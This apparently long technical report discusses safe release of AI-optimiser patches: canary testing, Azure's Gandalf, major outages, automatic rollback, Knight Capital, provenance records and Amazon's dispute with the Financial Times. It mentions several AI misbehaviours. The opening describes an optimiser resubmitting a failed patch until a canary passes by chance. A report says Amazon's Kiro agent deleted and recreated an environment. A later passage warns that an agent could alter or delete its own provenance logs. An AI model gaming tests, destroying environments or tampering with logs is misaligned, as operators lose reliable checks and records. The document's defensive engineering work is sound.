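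An optimiser could respond to a failed canary by resubmitting the same patch. A test with 80% power misses a faulty patch one time in five, so the patch has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Google's analysis service also learns what is normal from past releases, and Davidovič and Beyer warn that it eventually stops flagging a dangerous change if a user keeps retrying it. An automated pipeline should therefore count retries of the same patch and refuse them after the first failure unless someone finds an unrelated cause for the failure.

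Releasing patches in groups saves time. If 1% of patches are faulty, a group of 20 has an 18% chance of containing at least one faulty patch. The operator runs one canary for the whole group and, if it fails, keeps halving the group to find the faulty patch, which takes up to about five more canaries. This averages about two canaries per group, compared with 20 if each patch is tested separately. However, a good patch can hide a faulty one. If one patch saves 5% of processor time and another wastes 3%, the group still looks like an improvement.

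A single patch to shared code can also reach many services at once. Uber found that 1.4% of 500,000 changes to its main Go repository affected more than 100 services, and 0.3% affected more than 1,000. Each service may run its own canary, but if all the canaries start together, a fault that most of them miss can still spread through the company. It is safer to release such a patch to a few services first.

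### How Gandalf finds the faulty release

Microsoft's Azure cloud has more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of its machine clusters receive more than one. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Azure uses to decide which rollout, if any, caused a new fault.

Gandalf first groups error messages into types and predicts how often each should occur, based on the past 30 days. A count more than four standard deviations from the prediction is an anomaly. Each fault then votes for every component that was updated on the same machine shortly before it, and against every component updated shortly after, since an update can't cause a fault that preceded it. Gandalf calculates a score for each component:

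score = sum over time windows of weight × ln((votes for − votes against + 1) ÷ (votes against + 1))

The windows cover the first hour after an update, the first day, the first three days and the whole period since, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Suppose two updates each have 40 votes for them in one window. The first has 2 votes against, so its logarithm is ln(39/3), or about 2.6. The second has 30 against because the faults were already common before it arrived, so its logarithm is ln(11/31), or about −1.0.

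Gandalf also rules out an update if fewer than 80% of the machines with the fault had received it. It lowers the scores of old rollouts, so that new faults aren't attributed to them, and attributes the fault to the remaining component with the highest score. A classifier then determines whether to stop the rollout, based on how many machines, clusters and customers the fault affects. A quick analysis gives a decision in about five minutes, and a slower one, which covers the previous 30 days, takes about three hours.

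Over eight months in 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in software on the machines that host customers' programs. There, 92.4% of its alarms were correct, and no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage. For the services that manage the cloud, it checked more than 1,200 regional rollouts and raised 39 alarms, two of them false. It missed two real faults. Li and colleagues report this as 99.8% recall, but recall normally means the share of real faults caught, which would be 37 out of 39, or 95%. The higher figure seems to be the share of all rollouts in which Gandalf missed nothing. Catching 95% of faults is still very good when so many changes overlap.

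The voting works because updates reach different machines at different times. If 20 optimisation patches go out in one build, every machine receives them together, so the patches all get the same votes. An operator who wants to trace faults to individual patches should stagger them or give each one a different random set of machines.

Gandalf mainly checks for crashes, failed calls and poor performance. A canary judged only on these signals can pass a patch that gives wrong answers, as Anthropic's canary groups did in 2025. Operators should therefore include an output check, such as token replay, among the metrics.

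### Covering every chip, batch size and region

Some of the faults Gandalf caught would have escaped a short canary on typical machines. One update installed new drivers and firmware for network cards, but its script missed one hardware revision. Machines with that revision crashed between 24 and 72 hours later. Another update passed all the test regions and failed only in a region in southern France, where a different component was incompatible. Gandalf stopped that rollout after it affected three customer subscriptions.

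As with copied traffic, the operator should check each kind of chip separately, because an overall average can hide a fault. Suppose chip C handles 1% of requests, and a patch raises its error rate from 0.1% to 2.1% without affecting the other chips. The overall rate rises only from 0.10% to 0.12%, which takes 431,000 requests in each group to detect. Testing chip C alone takes only about 420 of its requests in each group. If each group receives 100 requests a second, one of which goes to chip C, the separate test takes seven minutes and the overall test takes 72. Separate tests for each chip produce more false alarms, so each should use a stricter threshold.

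If the canary servers receive less traffic than ordinary ones, they form smaller batches and may never run the code for large batches. Each canary server should carry a normal load, and the canary should run through the busiest hours, when Google says performance faults typically appear. The operator can also record the batch sizes the canary has handled and extend the release to more servers only when they cover the sizes seen in production.

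Regions differ in their languages, hardware, settings and busy hours. Microsoft releases changes to lightly used regions before busy ones, and then to one region in each pair before the other. For an optimisation patch, a sensible minimum is a canary that runs for a full day and covers every chip type and at least one region with each distinct configuration.

### Three outages that spread past the canary

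A canary release protects only against faults in changes that pass through it. Three large outages began when companies sent updates they regarded as data to almost every machine at once, and these made existing software fail.

The security company CrowdStrike runs a program on its customers' computers and regularly sends it files describing new threats. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released one such file at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, as part of regular operations. The component that checked the file expected different inputs from the component that interpreted it. In the company's analysis, quoted by SecurityWeek, the interpreter then read memory beyond its inputs. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that more than 8 million Windows systems went into reboot loops. CrowdStrike's *External Technical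 Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows installations of its program were back online by July 29.

A gradual release did not prevent Google Cloud's outage on June 12, 2025. On May 29, Google added a check to the service that enforces customers' usage limits, and introduced it region by region. Only a particular kind of policy change could trigger the faulty part of the code, and none occurred during the rollout, so the rollout never tested it. According to Google's report, quoted by Willison (2025), a policy with unintended blank fields was then copied around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, and the service crashed repeatedly in every region. BTW Media reports that the outage affected more than 50 cloud services and lasted over seven hours, although most regions recovered within two.

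Cloudflare (2025) describes a November 18 outage on its network, which carries traffic for many websites. A change to database permissions had filled a file with duplicate rows. The file listed the features that a machine-learning model uses to recognise automated visitors, and Cloudflare sent a new version to its whole network every few minutes. To save time, the software reserved memory in advance for up to 200 features, far more than the roughly 60 in use. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed.

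Cloudflare was introducing the database change gradually, which made the fault harder to recognise. Every five minutes, the file came from either an updated or an old part of the database, so the network failed, recovered and failed again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Main traffic recovered after about three hours. Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which did not crash but silently gave every visitor a score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have blocked many real people.

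Optimised modules can spread in the same way. A service may load a new kernel, a table that maps input sizes to kernels, or a WebAssembly function without restarting. An operator can easily treat these as data, but they should go through the same stages as any other release. The operator should also count how often the canary runs the new module, because the canary doesn't test a module it never calls. If a module fails to load or exceeds a limit, the service should keep using the old one. After its outage, Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users and add more switches for turning features off across the network.

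Chen and Nalla don't describe a canary for Datadog's Unicron, but Datadog could add one. At the 26,263 messages a second in their test, a canary that received 1% of messages would take about 27 minutes to receive 431,000, so Unicron could accept a new version only every half hour instead of every five minutes.

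## When does automatic rollback limit the harm, and when does it fail?

With automatic rollback, the release pipeline returns the service to an earlier version when a measurement crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to decide. This limits how long users receive a faulty patch's answers, while a canary release limits how many users receive them. Rollback works well for crashes and slowdowns, but it doesn't help with a silent error until a monitor detects it. It also can't undo what the patched version has already written, sent or revealed.

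### The parts of automatic rollback

Automatic rollback needs a trigger, a retained earlier version, a switch between the two versions, and a check that the service has recovered.

Automatic rollback is triggered by a rule about a metric, such as "more than 1% of requests fail for five minutes". AWS's *Amazon ECS introduces 1-click rollbacks for service deployments* (2025) describes two automatic triggers in ECS, a service that runs customers' programs on Amazon's cloud. One responds when new copies of a program fail to start, and the other responds to alarms on measurements such as processor load and response time. AWS added a manual rollback button for bad releases that neither trigger catches. These would include a patch that returns fast but wrong answers, unless an alarm also covers the outputs.

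Automatic rollback is fast when its trigger works. Clare Liguori, who wrote Amazon's guide to "hands-off" deployment, said in 2021 that if a release sets off an alarm, the pipeline is usually rolling it back before the on-call engineer has logged in (quoted by Graphite, a code-review tool company).

Automatic rollback works only if the earlier version still exists. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, describes an AWS outage in October 2025 that began in the software that publishes a database service's network addresses. One copy of this software stalled, then applied an old plan after another copy had already applied a newer one. While clearing out old plans, the second copy deleted the record that had just gone live. The database service was down for nearly three hours. A pipeline that deletes old builds needs to check first which build is in service.

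The slowest kind of switch reinstalls the old program on every server. According to AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies*, a typical release replaces at most a third of the servers at a time, and a fast rollback can proceed at the same rate. A feature flag is quicker because it is a setting that turns new code off without a new release, as AWS's *Implement change* explains. For an optimisation patch, the program would contain both the old and new functions, and the flag would choose between them. But engineers have to build the flag in beforehand, because adding one during an outage requires a new release.

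After a rollback, the metric that triggered it should return to normal within a few minutes. If it doesn't, either the patch was not the cause or its effects have remained after its removal. The pipeline should then alert a person instead of rolling back further.

### How much harm a fault does first

The number of bad answers that users receive is

request rate × exposed share × fault rate × (detection time + reversal time)

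The exposed share is the proportion of requests that go to the patched version, and the fault rate is the proportion of its answers that are wrong. Suppose a service handles 10,000 requests a second, with an exposed share of 1% and a fault rate of 5%. Users receive five bad answers a second. If recovery takes 32 minutes (1,920 seconds), they receive 9,600 in total. If the patch were fully released, they would receive 960,000 in the same time.

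Detection usually takes most of that time. If the operator takes 30 of the 32 minutes to notice the fault and two to reverse it, halving the detection time prevents 4,500 bad answers, compared with 300 for halving the reversal time. The imbalance is much larger for silent errors. Anthropic took eight days to reverse the misconfiguration behind the stray characters in Claude's replies. Over eight days, the 1% canary in this example would produce about 3.5 million bad answers, more than three times as many as a full release rolled back after 32 minutes.

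Many companies take much longer than 32 minutes to restore service, even when they know something is wrong. DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers for its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025). Only 21% of respondents said they generally restore service within an hour of a bad change, and about 44% said it takes them more than a day.

The exposed share of traffic also grows during a release, so widening too early can undo the protection of a canary. Suppose the monitor needs 90 minutes to detect the fault, and the operator spends 30 minutes at 1%, 30 at 10% and 30 at 100%. Users receive 999,000 bad answers before the monitor detects the fault. Staying at 1% for all 90 minutes would have limited the total to 27,000, although with so little traffic the monitor would need to check more of the canary's answers to detect the fault as quickly.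 Brooker (2022) makes the general point that releasing in stages doesn't make a fault less likely, and limits the damage only if faults become visible before the next stage and someone is looking for them. Amazon waits hours between stages and takes most of a week to reach all its regions, according to paddo.

A more sensitive trigger detects bad patches sooner but also rolls back more good ones. Rolling back a good optimisation patch costs very little. If a patch would save 1% on a service that costs $10 million a year, each day of delay loses about $270 in savings. The operator can therefore set a much more sensitive trigger for an optimisation patch than for an urgent security fix.

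### What rollback cannot undo

AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* reports that the most common obstacle to rollback is a change in the format of the data that programs store or exchange. In one of its examples, which could easily be an optimisation patch, new code starts compressing data before saving it to disk. After a rollback, the old version can't read the data that the new version compressed. The same problem can appear during the release, when servers still running the old version try to read what the updated servers have written.

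The change can be as small as one number. In another AWS example, two servers send each other a signal every five seconds to show that they are running, and each closes the connection if the signal is late. A patch that halves this traffic by sending a signal every ten seconds would make servers on the old version close their connections to servers on the new one.

Wrong values are harder to find when they are in the right format. If a faulty patch stores 0 where it should store 5, the old version will read the 0 after the rollback without raising an error. Engineers then have to work out which records the patched version wrote. AWS labels stored data with its format version. Labelling it with the build that wrote it would make this search much easier.

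A cache can also keep serving a patch's mistakes after a rollback. If the patched version caches a wrong answer for 24 hours, the old version may return that answer for most of a day after a 32-minute incident. The operator can prevent this by including the build's version in each cache key, so that the old version ignores anything the new one saved. However, each new version then starts with an empty cache and runs slowly until the cache fills.

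Rollback can't reverse effects outside the company. As paddo points out, a payment or an email can't be undone, only followed by a correcting transaction, which engineers need to write in advance. Leaked information is worse because nothing can make it private again. Suppose a patch shortens a cache's labels by leaving out the customer's number. Two customers who make the same request then share an entry, and the second sees the first's data. Rollback stops further leaks, but the first customer's data has already been exposed.

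The formula counts all bad answers equally, so it understates the harm from patches like these. An operator can sometimes delay the irreversible step, for instance by holding outgoing emails until the monitor has had time to check the answers behind them. If the step can't be delayed, the checks before release have to prevent most of the harm.

### Releasing a new format in two phases

AWS avoids the format problem by splitting the change into two releases, which it calls Prepare and Activate. Its example replaces one text format with another, but the same steps work for compression.

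| Version | Can read | Writes | Safe rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1, the original | Plain data | Plain data | Not applicable |
| V2, Prepare | Plain and compressed data | Plain data | To V1, because no compressed data exists yet |
| V3, Activate | Plain and compressed data | Compressed data | To V2, but not to V1 |

Every server must be running V2 before any server moves to V3. Many release tools report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy, so AWS checks that every server has V2. It then usually waits a few days before Activate, because going back to V1 is no longer safe once V3 has written data. After Activate, the software must still be able to read plain data until engineers have converted every old record.

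AWS tests both the deployment and the rollback of these changes on a test system with simulated traffic. It updates about half the servers, then the rest, and then returns them all to the old version. Each stage lasts long enough for every background job to run at least once. Two earlier versions of this test missed faults because the old and new software never ran together. One test system had a single server for each service, and the other updated all its servers at once.

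An eight-and-a-half-hour outage at Microsoft in October 2025 shows that keeping a good earlier version is not enough. According to paddo, valid customer settings passed through two versions of the control software for Azure Front Door, which routes web traffic, and the result triggered a dormant bug. Microsoft released changes in stages and had a known-good snapshot, but it had no test of the two versions together.

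### Patches that depend on each other

Suppose one patch keeps a list sorted, and a later patch replaces a slow search with a binary search, which works only on sorted lists. If the operator removes only the earlier patch, the program still runs but the search silently misses records.

Returning to a complete earlier build is usually safer than removing one patch from the middle, because the earlier build has already served users. If the operator released twenty patches one at a time, only 21 of the roughly one million possible combinations have ever run in production, and removing only the third patch creates a new one. However, returning to an earlier build also removes every later change, perhaps including a security fix, until engineers put the good ones back through the release gates.

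There may also be a limit to how far back a service can safely roll. In the compression example, returning to V1 is unsafe once V3 has run, and an optimiser that releases 20 builds a day could put dozens of builds between them. Each build should therefore record the oldest version it can safely roll back to, and the pipeline should block rollbacks to anything older.

Removing an old workaround makes the system depend on the change meant to replace it, which is easy to overlook. In Anthropic's case, reversing only the rewrite of the token-picking code would have restored the original fault without its workaround, so a pipeline should treat two such changes as one. An optimiser may well propose removing workarounds because they can look like wasted work. The best protection is a test that fails when the workaround is missing.

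Small losses can also accumulate without triggering a rollback. Singer reports in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* that individual releases of Spotify's app could look healthy while small regressions built up over time. If 20 patches each slow a service by 0.2%, it ends up about 4% slower, but rolling back the latest patch recovers only 0.2%. Comparing speed, as well as outputs, with a fixed older version would reveal the total slowdown.

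### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, a faulty release cost the US stockbroker Knight Capital over $460 million, and an attempt to undo the release made the fault worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the incident.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight wrote new code for the router to replace a function called Power Peg, which the company had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and never tested Power Peg again.

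Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time from July 27. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When trading began on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because the check that should have stopped it no longer worked.

While looking for the cause, Knight removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers began running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

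The old version had been harmless for years only because no order carried the flag, and orders still carried it when Knight restored the old code. An automatic rollback with the same instructions would have made the same mistake faster. Rolling back one server first and watching how many orders it sent would probably have exposed the problem within seconds, and disconnecting the router would have stopped the losses. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned.

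Detection failed as well. Starting at 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight also had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a further $12 million to settle the charges.

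### Does easy rollback make releases careless?

If undoing a release is easy, a company may check its patches less carefully, which could cancel the benefit of rollback. If rollback cuts the harm from each faulty patch by 90%, a company that releases more than ten times as many faulty patches causes more harm in total than it would without rollback. Rollback doesn't reduce the harm from errors that no monitor detects, so each additional patch with such an error adds its full harm.

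Companies appear to be checking changes less. The telemetry firm Faros AI found that changes merged without any review rose by 31.3% across 22,000 developers, according to paddo. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 200 engineering leaders, and 78% reported more production incidents traceable to AI-written code. As paddo notes, neither source links individual unreviewed changes to later failures or shows that easy rollback caused the decline in review.

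Part of the case for frequent, reversible releases comes from companies that make them successfully. According to paddo, Stripe released its payments software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases, or 18%, while keeping reliability above 99.999%. A service can therefore reverse about three releases a day and still be very reliable. Stripe's rollback rate is far higher than ECO's 0.5%, but Stripe doesn't say how many of its rollbacks were false alarms.

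DORA's survey also found that the two best-performing groups of teams, about 40% of respondents, released changes quickly and had few failures. This may be partly because small changes are easier to check and undo, but skilled teams may simply be better at both speed and stability. A survey can't separate these explanations.

In the same survey, people who relied on AI more reported faster delivery but also more instability, which DORA measures by how often changes need immediate repair and how many releases are unplanned fixes. A year earlier, DORA had estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption came with a 7.2% increase in instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that speed improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

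DORA then tested the argument that AI makes up for failures by helping teams fix them quickly, which predicts that instability should do less damage where people use AI more. It found no evidence of this, and instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout. This is good evidence against assuming that AI's speed will compensate for its failures. It is weaker evidence about automatic rollback, because the test compared levels of AI use and not methods of recovery. The survey is also from mid-2025, when 61% of respondents had never used AI agents that work without direct oversight.

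DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) treats instability as a cost of adopting AI. InfoQ (2026) reports that in DORA's sample calculation, the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%, and downtime costs rise by $344,000 a year. According to Kodus' *DORA 2026*, the calculation also assumes that releases increase from 50 to 56 a year, each failure takes four hours to recover from, and downtime costs $100,000 an hour. Expected failures therefore rise from 2.5 to 3.36 a year, and their cost from $1 million to $1.344 million. Cutting recovery time to three hours would cancel nearly all of the added cost. These numbers are illustrative assumptions, but they show why fast recovery is valuable when failures are visible.

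The worry about carelessness is therefore much stronger for silent or irreversible faults than for crashes and slowdowns. An operator can limit the risk by pausing the optimiser when rollbacks exceed a set number, and by checking after each one which earlier gate should have caught the fault. Spotify made a similar adjustment after an automated software upgrade passed its checks but failed in production. Singer reports that the company strengthened its safeguards and expanded its capacity for rollback. It also now schedules automated changes for the responsible teams' working hours. Delaying an optimisation patch until morning loses only a few hours of savings.

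## What should be recorded about where a patch came from?

When an operator rolls back a faulty patch, the next job is to find any others like it. This requires a tamper-evident provenance record of what produced each patch, which checks it passed and where it is running. Git, the usual version-control system, records who committed a change, and the test system records whether the tests passed. TODO Group (2026), an association of companies' open-source offices, points out that these records may not show how an AI helped write the change or how closely people oversaw it.

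### The fields of a useful record

| Field | What to store | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact version, not a name such as "latest" | Which other patches might share this model's mistakes? |
| Instructions and search settings | Prompt, tools, tests the model could see, number of candidates tried | What was the optimiser's task, and how long did it search? |
| Parent commit | The version of the code that the optimiser started from | What did the surrounding code look like, and which patches came later? |
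| Test and traffic results | Inputs, tolerances, number of distinct copied requests, all failures | How rare a fault could have escaped? |
| Human edits and approvals | The model's original patch, the final patch, the approvers' names | Who changed the patch, and who accepted it? |
| Build identity | Source commit, build service, settings, hash of the finished program | Is the program in service the one that passed the checks? |
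| Machines now running it | A live list of machines and the hash of the program on each | Who is exposed, and is a removal complete? |

Failures are as important to record as passes. An optimiser that keeps resubmitting a faulty patch may eventually get it past a canary by chance, and a record of only the pass would hide the earlier attempts.

The operator has to save the patch itself and the evidence about it, because running the model again on the same prompt may produce a different patch and so can't be used to check the record. The record should stay fixed after release. The list of machines running the program changes constantly, so it belongs in a separate database, linked to the record by the program's hash.

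### Signed statements, build levels and public logs

in-toto is an open format for signed statements about software. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a statement has a subject, which is one or more files identified by their hashes, and a predicate, which is the claim about them. A canary's statement might give the hash of a program and report that 431,000 requests in each group showed no rise in errors. An outer envelope carries a signature, which, according to SLSA's *Software attestations*, identifies whoever made the statement.

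Each gate can sign its own statement about the program's hash, and the release tool can reject any program missing one of these statements. Because in-toto matches files only by hash, changing a single byte leaves a program with no valid statements. If the release tool requires a speed test, a late edit like the one that made an ECO patch slow would therefore need a new test.

A signature proves that someone with access to the key signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since, so its value depends on who has that access. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of industry guidelines, grades build services partly on this basis, and its *Build* page defines four levels.

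| Level | What the build service does | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing required | None |
| 1 | Records how it built the program | Catches honest mistakes, but the record is trivial to forge |
| 2 | Runs on a hosted platform that signs the record | Reveals changes made after the build |
| 3 | Also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from build steps | Resists tampering during the build |

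An operator with an AI optimiser should aim for level 3. Builds often run tests, so they may execute the optimiser's code before anyone has approved it. At level 2, that code might be able to reach the signing key.

In May 2026, attackers got their own code to run inside the release pipeline of TanStack, a family of open-source web libraries, and published 84 malicious package files with valid signatures. SLSA (2026) explains that the accompanying records correctly named the repository, the build service and the workflow. The build service met SLSA level 2, and the isolation required at level 3 would have blocked the attackers' route. Both pipeline runs that published the files ended in failure, so an alert on releases from failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

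Even SLSA level 3 doesn't show that the code is correct, and SLSA explicitly excludes code quality from what it covers. A patch that stores 0 in place of 5 can have a perfect build record. The signatures on Unicron's modules don't show that the code is correct either.

Version 1.2 of SLSA added a Source Track, which covers how a commit came about, including whether the repository enforced its review rules and which identities took part. TODO Group says that existing formats may still not capture which model was used, what instructions it was given and how much human review followed, and discusses an "AI bill of materials" to fill this gap. OpenFab, an experimental tool, produces one by running checks on AI-written code, signing a record of the process and requiring a chosen number of human approvals.

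Sigstore, a free signing system, adds a public log called Rekor. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* says the log is meant to prevent anyone from making a signature and then hiding it. Logs of this kind repeatedly combine the hashes of their entries in pairs until a single hash summarises the whole log, so changing an old entry would change that hash. Proving that one entry is among a million takes only about 20 hashes.

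Sigstore's *Rekor v2* announcement says the new version has built-in witnessing, in which independent parties check and sign summaries of the log so that its operator can't rewrite it unnoticed. The log shows that a statement existed by a certain time and hasn't been altered since, but not that the statement is true. A company that wants to keep its patches confidential can run its own Rekor server and ask outsiders to witness only the summaries.

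### Marking the lines an AI wrote

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format for recording which lines came from an AI. Each record lists ranges of lines in a file and can label them human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) post lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among the supporters. In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) assessment reported early interest from teams that need to trace AI-written code.

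The format alone is too permissive to support a recall. The model's name is optional, and the smallest valid record shows only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file. The format also has no field for a signature. The hash in its examples is short and designed for fast matching, so anyone could easily write different code with the same hash. An operator could fix both problems by requiring the model's name and putting the trace inside a signed in-toto statement.

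Cursor does not specify how to store traces or handle rebases. A rebase moves Git commits onto a newer version of the code and gives them new identifiers, so a trace that refers to an old identifier can lose its link to the commit. Birkholz and Heldt (2026) are drafting a broader format that combines line-by-line attribution with a record of the whole AI session.

A commit trailer, a labelled line at the end of a commit message, is simpler. The Linux kernel project introduced an "Assisted-by" trailer for AI assistance in a policy that, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), shipped with Linux 7.0. Contributors were supposed to name both the tool and the model version.

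In July, a few months into the policy, the developer Christian Brauner proposed dropping the model's name, arguing that it gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. In the mailing-list discussion *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons for keeping it. The project could use the name to find the affected commits if a court ruled against one model, or if a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw. He wouldn't guess whether the name would ever prove useful for either purpose.

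Layton proposed abolishing the Assisted-by trailer because not everyone used it and its purpose was unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that he wanted to get people to follow the rule instead (quoted in Koolstra, 2026). Corbet noted that at least one maintainer was removing the trailers before accepting patches. By September, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* page called only for "Assisted-by: LLM". The documentation no longer calls for the trailer at all, but it still requires a human to review AI-written code and take full responsibility for it.

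The kernel project depended on many contributors to report which tools they used. A company that runs its own optimiser is in a much better position, because its pipeline can write the record when it calls the model and reject any patch without one.

### Recalling one model's patches

Suppose an operator discovers that version 3.1 of a model often mishandles C++ maps, for instance by using the shortcut that stores 0 for a new key. The optimiser has released 6,000 patches. From the records, the operator identifies the 1,400 that version 3.1 wrote, then searches their text and finds 90 that touch a map. The operator then checks the list of machines and finds that 60 of the 90 are still in service.

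Removing 60 patches takes time because each removal is a change that should go through the release gates. The operator can start with the patches that could be doing the most harm. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit on each patch's fault rate from its clean run on copied traffic. Multiplying that limit by the number of requests per hour gives a likely upper limit on the number of bad answers the patch produces each hour. The table shows four of the 60 patches.

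| Patch | Requests per second | Distinct copied requests, no mismatch | Upper limit on fault rate | Upper limit on bad answers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 3 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 18 |
| B | 200 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 72 |
| C | 1,000 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 36 |
| D | 10 | None | No limit | 36,000 |

The operator should remove patch D first. It handles few requests, but nobody tested it on copied traffic, so all its answers could be wrong. Patch A, the busiest, can wait until last because its traffic test was so large. If C writes to a database, the operator should probably remove it before B despite its lower figure, because stored errors remain after the patch is removed.

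The patches went out over several months, so returning to a build that predates them would also discard many good changes. The operator would instead write new patches that restore the old lines. The parent commits show which patches came later, and if one of those changed the same function, the operator may have to remove both together. The operator can then use the list of machines to confirm that no server still runs the faulty code. Such a list would have shown Knight Capital that one of its eight servers had missed the new release.

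Without these records, the operator would have to examine every use of a map. If there were 40,000 uses and each took ten minutes to check, this would take about 6,700 hours, compared with 10 hours for the 60 live patches. Software that searches for the known shortcut would be much quicker and would find the same mistake in human-written code, so the operator should use it as well. But it would miss mistakes that take an unfamiliar form.

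### Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times

In early 2026, Amazon and the Financial Times publicly disagreed about whether AI tools had contributed to outages. According to GeekWire, the newspaper reported in February that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change an AWS system in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption and told the newspaper that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

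Amazon replied that a user's misconfigured access controls caused the interruption, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It said the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had used a role with broader permissions than expected. The newspaper had also reported a second incident. Amazon said it was entirely false that this incident had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had occurred elsewhere in Amazon. The company did add mandatory peer review for production access.

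The argument resumed in March, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a Financial Times report about an internal document that named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter. The newspaper had seen two versions of the document and said the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss the outages. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the newspaper also reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by less senior colleagues.

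Amazon replied that only one of the recent retail incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that it had not added approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes reports of a temporary requirement for extra approvals and documentation on about 335 critical retail systems. The requirement could apply to all changes to those systems, whether a person or an AI wrote them, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Amazon's denial.

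The two accounts of the outages may also be compatible. An engineer who acts on an AI tool's bad advice makes an AI-assisted change without releasing any AI-written code. The internal document reportedly covered months of incidents, while Amazon's reply covered about a week of outages.

None of this shows whether AI-written changes are more dangerous than human-written ones. To compare them, we would need to know how many changes of each kind Amazon released and how many incidents each kind caused. Of these four numbers, Amazon has published only the number of incidents caused by AI-written code, which was zero, and only for a few outages. Suppose there were four outages, all caused by code changes, and the two kinds of change were equally risky. If AI wrote half of all changes, there would be a 6% chance that AI-written code caused none of the outages, so Amazon's zero would be modest evidence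 that AI-written code is safer. If AI wrote a tenth of them, the chance would be 66%, and the zero would be almost no evidence.

Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth. The Stack notes that Amazon publishes only about one full post-mortem a year. Companies that recorded where each patch came from could publish the four numbers without revealing any code. They should also break those numbers down by type of change and by how important the system is, because engineers may give AI the easier work.

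### What a record can miss

Many patches have more than one author. The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* gives the example of a file that an AI tool generated and a person then cleaned up by hand. Saving the model's original patch alongside the final one shows who introduced a fault, at least when the fault lies in a particular line, whereas labelling the file "mixed" does not.

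Records also miss AI use that nobody reports. An engineer can copy code from a chat window into an ordinary commit, which will list only a human author. If a company counts such changes as human-written, its comparison of incident rates between AI-written and human-written changes will be wrong. Changes of uncertain origin should have their own category.

Storing the logs costs little. If the optimiser tries 100 candidates per patch and each produces 50 kilobytes of text, the logs for 10,000 patches take up about 50 gigabytes. Keeping them confidential is harder, because prompts and test inputs can contain customers' data or company secrets. The operator can keep this material in a restricted store, delete it when its retention period ends, and put only its hash in the signed record. An investigator with access can use the hash to check that the material is genuine while it exists, but can't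 recover the material from the hash after it is deleted.

The optimiser may also be able to write its own log. One Agent Trace tool, *agent-trace CLI*, by default saves its records in a folder in the developer's home directory. An AI agent running with the developer's permissions could change or delete them, by accident or on purpose. A public log would reveal later changes to an entry, but not that the entry was false from the start. The service that calls the model should therefore record the model's version and instructions, the test system should sign the results, and the optimiser should have no access to either system's keys.

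## What do safety-critical software standards require before a change is released?

Safety standards for aircraft, industrial systems, cars and medical devices require an organisation that changes approved safety-critical software to record the change, work out what it could affect, authorise it and verify every affected part again before release. This applies even to a patch meant only to improve speed. Google and Datadog, by contrast, gather some of their evidence about a patch after it reaches production.

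### The four standards and their current editions

| Standard | Use | Current edition | Rules for changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | 2011 | Section 12.1 (modifying existing software), section 7 (configuration management) |
| IEC 61508-3 | Industrial safety systems, such as emergency shutdown controls | 2010 | Clause 7.8 (modification), clause 6.2.3 (configuration management) |
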